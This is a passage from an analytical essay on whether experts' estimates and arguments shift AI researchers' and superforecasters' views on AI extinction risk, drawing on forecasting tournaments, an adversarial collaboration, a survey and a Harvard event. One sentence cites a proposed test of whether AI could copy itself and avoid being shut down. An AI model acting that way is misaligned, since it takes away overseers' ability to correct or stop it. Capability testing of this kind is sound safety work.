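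Grace also concedes a more important problem with the wording. The direct questions combine extinction and severe disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of the risk respondents assigned to each. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and she has the impression that AI researchers often worry more about those. Researchers who read a summary that mentions only extinction could end up with a less accurate idea of what their colleagues believe than they had before.

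## Experts shown other experts' estimates and arguments

None of the experiments described so far tested a consensus cue alone on AI researchers by telling a randomly chosen half of them what their colleagues believe. The closest evidence comes from four studies in which people with some claim to expertise encountered other experts' estimates or arguments, usually both. Only one of the four randomly assigned what each person read, and its texts contained much more than a report of expert opinion.

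### A tournament that paid people to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, some superforecasters and others experts in a relevant field. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts probably took the risk of extinction more seriously than most scientists do.

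Participants made forecasts individually and in teams, and had four months to discuss them. Each team also summarized in writing the arguments behind its members' differing forecasts. Participants who disagreed therefore saw each other's arguments as well as their forecasts, and either could have changed their minds.

The organisers couldn't reward accuracy on questions about 2100 in the usual way, because nobody will know the answers in time to pay a prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already named slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. For the long-run questions, the institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Superforecasters had a financial reason to learn what the experts believed, but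 they could earn the bonus without agreeing with them.

The table gives the final median estimates for AI. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

After the discussion, the experts' median for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. The institute found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

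Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one said that a single pandemic forecast took about 90 minutes and that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another could not remember ever changing his mind in a written comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

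Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A change in the experts' median could therefore reflect who left as much as who changed their mind. The tournament also had no comparison group that kept forecasting without seeing anyone else's estimates, so even a large shift would have been hard to attribute to seeing those estimates.

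The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* suggested another explanation. Many participants may have barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions may not have been enough to absorb them. The institute designed its next project partly to test this explanation.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the institute held an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute must describe each other's views fairly and work out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the 22 participants, 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned". The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI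 safety researchers and generalist researchers familiar with AI, whom the team expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's position. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. This is far more exposure to other people's estimates than any consensus message provides.

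Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
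| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. In the concerned group, six of the eleven members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a sceptic's argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

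One of the three had lowered their extinction estimate from 60% to 30%, partly crediting a shift in public awareness that was culminating in "a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was probably the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which appeared in the project's last days. If so, the signatures helped lower the expert's estimate by suggesting that people would act on the danger. An experimenter who measured only extinction estimates could mistake that response for a failure to persuade.

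How far each group deferred to the other depends on the scale used to measure it. The two groups' medians started 24.9 points apart. The concerned group's median fell by 5 points, which implies a weight of 5 / 24.9 ≈ 0.20 on the sceptics' estimate in the weighted-average model used earlier for anchoring. The sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 points, which implies a weight of about 0.001 on the concerned group's estimate. By this measure, the concerned group was about 250 times as willing to compromise.

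That comparison is unfair to the sceptics. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 may regard 1 in 500 as a big concession, although it adds only 0.1 percentage points. Forecasters who think this way work in odds, and the natural scale for them is the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, the sceptics' median went from −6.91 to −6.72 and the concerned group's from −1.10 to −1.39. The starting gap was 5.81, so the weights are

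0.18 / 5.81 ≈ 0.03 for the sceptics

0.29 / 5.81 ≈ 0.05 for the concerned group

Both groups then look almost equally unmoved. These weights are also rough upper limits on the other side's influence, because they include changes that some participants attributed to the news. As in the tournament, nobody was randomly assigned to see or not see the opposing estimates.

If each group had given the other's estimate the same weight as its own, they would have met at about 12.6% by averaging percentages, or about 1.8% by averaging log-odds. So even if both groups had wanted to compromise, they would first have had to agree on how to average their estimates.

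### Why neither side deferred

Lack of understanding is not a very convincing explanation for the gap between the two groups. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants at the end for the best arguments on both sides, each group's account of the other's case closely resembled what the other group had written. The researchers concede that people may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it deeply. But each group clearly knew the other's arguments, and more explanation of the same kind seems unlikely to have closed such a large gap.

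Their starting assumptions differed much more. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, that many separate things would have to go wrong, and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, other species often die out, as large mammals did on most continents when humans reached them. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

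A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann suggests that such disagreements shouldn't last. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people who start with the same probabilities must end up with the same estimate if they know each other's current estimates and know each other to be rational. Each estimate reveals something about the evidence behind it, so people keep adjusting their own until they have nothing more to learn from each other's. The paper calls the assumption of identical starting probabilities problematic, and the two groups in the collaboration certainly started with different ones.

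People who start with different estimates can respond to evidence in the same way and still move further apart. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned participant who puts it at 25% both learn something that is twice as likely if the catastrophe will happen as if it will not. Under Bayes' rule, both should double their odds. The sceptic moves to about 0.2% and the concerned participant to 40%, so the gap grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

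Much of the disagreement was also about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. A communicator could truthfully report that both groups saw a large long-run danger, even though their estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred on the question that makes headlines.

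The narrow definition of catastrophe also widened the gap, but it cannot explain most of it. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the 2024 summary by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, wrote that he roughly shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction itself was perhaps five times less likely. Yet when the team asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

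Participants may also have doubted that the other side was competent to judge. Seven of the eleven sceptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not. These ratings don't suggest contempt, but participants could have enjoyed the discussion and still distrusted the other side's forecasts. One sceptic complained that the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", which, if true, would make that group's agreement with one another weak evidence.

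Neither group had a track record on long-run AI forecasts that could settle the matter, but some short-run evidence is now available. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that language models later achieved.

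| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Superforecasters now have a reason to give more weight to AI experts' views on how fast AI will improve. That reason applies less strongly to the experts' extinction estimates, because the sceptics already expected very powerful AI this century and mainly doubted that it would kill everyone.

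The explanation most relevant to consensus cues is that participants had already taken the other side's opinion into account. The sceptics had spent four months of 2022 in a tournament with worried experts, and the institute picked them partly because their estimates were still below 1% at the end. Hearing again in 2023 that some experts said 25% told them almost nothing new. Because the project recruited people who had already resisted a similar message, it probably understates how much superforecasters would change their estimates on first seeing those of the experts.

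A change in experts' estimates may be more persuasive than the estimates themselves. Participants in both groups indicated that their own forecasts would depend heavily on whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change among people whose reasoning they trust would signal surprising new evidence, though they cannot rule out ordinary social pressure. A report that researchers' median estimate had doubled might influence an expert who had dismissed the original figure. But the participants were predicting their own reactions, and they were thinking of peers on their own side rather than AI researchers in general.

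The groups also expected direct evidence to matter. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. If direct evidence would narrow the gap so little, a survey percentage could hardly have narrowed it more.

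Failure to converge is common in adversarial collaborations on other topics. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had taken part in such projects said whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too mixed to count either way. These scholars were typically arguing over experiments they could run together. The experts debating AI risk can't run an experiment on human extinction, so they had less to compel them to change their minds.

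### A passage by Stuart Russell

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a small survey that, unlike both forecasting projects, used random assignment. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. All respondents had a publication, graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, read one randomly assigned text, and rated the statements again.

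| Text | Why Field included it |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, *Myths and Moonshine* | A summary of fears about AI by a highly respected researcher |
| Bill Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* | An influential warning that focuses on other technologies |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | A vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future |
| A *WIRED* article on preventing malicious use of AI | A baseline that doesn't mention extinction |

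Russell's passage is the best test of a prominent colleague's authority, because he co-wrote a leading AI textbook that many respondents had probably studied from. Readers rated his passage the most plausible and convincing, but it did not change their views about AI significantly more than the other texts did. Opinion shifted slightly towards concern after the readings, but neither that shift nor any difference between the four groups was statistically significant.

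The survey could have detected only a large effect. Just 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal. By the formula used for the AI Impacts poll, two groups of 22 that answer once have an 80% chance of revealing an effect size of

d = √(15.7 / 22) ≈ 0.84

Comparing each person's two answers would bring this down to about 0.38 if the answers correlated at 0.9. That is about 0.4 points on the five-point scale for the statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. There was little room for such a rise, since 77% agreed before reading anything and the average was already 3.92. Another worry is that 24 people stopped before the end. If those who disliked a particular text were more likely to stop, the people who remained in each group were no longer a random selection.

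Field concludes that "expert-backed perspectives" were generally better received than alarmist scenarios or media pieces. That interpretation goes beyond his data. The differences in belief change were not significant, and one text by one famous researcher can't represent expert backing in general. The other two writers also had credentials. Joy co-founded Sun Microsystems, and Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI.

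Even a large advantage for Russell would not show that his name persuaded anyone, because his passage also differed from the others in its argument, subject and tone. Researchers may have preferred the way he writes, and his text might have done just as well under an unknown researcher's name. Field cites Vael Gates's earlier interviews with about 100 AI experts, which found that machine-learning researchers like material that is technical, not very philosophical and written by people in their field.

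When asked in writing what was implausible about the text they had read, several respondents objected to extending a trend line into the future, and one compared this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's use of Moore's law. Because the question invited such criticism, the comments don't show that authority had no effect. They do suggest that machine-learning researchers can check whether an extrapolation makes sense, whereas laypeople may have to rely on the author's reputation.

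An experiment that varied only the passage's attribution, like the test proposed for the 2023 statement, would separate the effect of Russell's authority from the effect of his argument. Another group could read only that Russell considers the risk serious. This message is the closest to a consensus cue, though it describes only one expert's view. Some AI researchers would recognise the passage or already know his view, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

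### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience heard Nate Soares speak in person for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens humanity. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event, choosing one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares their answers by how much they said they had previously heard about the subject.

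| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The more people said they already knew, the less they moved upward, and the self-described experts moved only down. But the expert result consists of two people. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, two people who moved would both go down a quarter of the time:

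0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

None of the ten experts moved up, which is slightly more informative. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as someone who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did. The experts may therefore have been no different from other well-informed people. They did differ from the newcomers, nine of whom moved up. If those nine moves had been distributed at random among the 25 people in the two groups, the chance that all nine would be newcomers' is about 1 in 400.

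Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event, so a ceiling effect, in which people can't rise much because they start near the top, doesn't explain the result well. Similar averages could still hide a difference. If half of the experts had started above 95% and half below 5%, the group's average would have looked unremarkable, but the first half could not have moved up a range. The ranges in the middle were also 20 points wide, so an expert could have gone from 42% to 58% without appearing to change.

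A simpler explanation is that the experts already knew the arguments. An expert who has read the case for extinction many times learns little from another hour of it, just as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration learned little from hearing the worried experts' estimates again. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may instead have responded to the counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human writing helps language models understand human values. That could explain why two of them lowered their estimates, but two people are too few to need a special explanation.

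The survey's measure of expertise is another problem. Participants rated their familiarity only after the event, so those who had just changed their minds may have decided that they had known less than they thought, and those who were unimpressed may have felt more like experts. The question also measured how much they had heard about arguments for existential risk, not whether they worked on AI, so a campaigner who had never trained a model could choose "expert level" and a computer-vision researcher who had ignored the debate could choose "a little".

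The event had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise in newcomers' estimates came from the arguments, from Soares's standing as a specialist or from a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. The experts had also chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most AI researchers start from much lower estimates than that audience did, so their estimates would have more room to rise, and they would probably be much less interested in attending.
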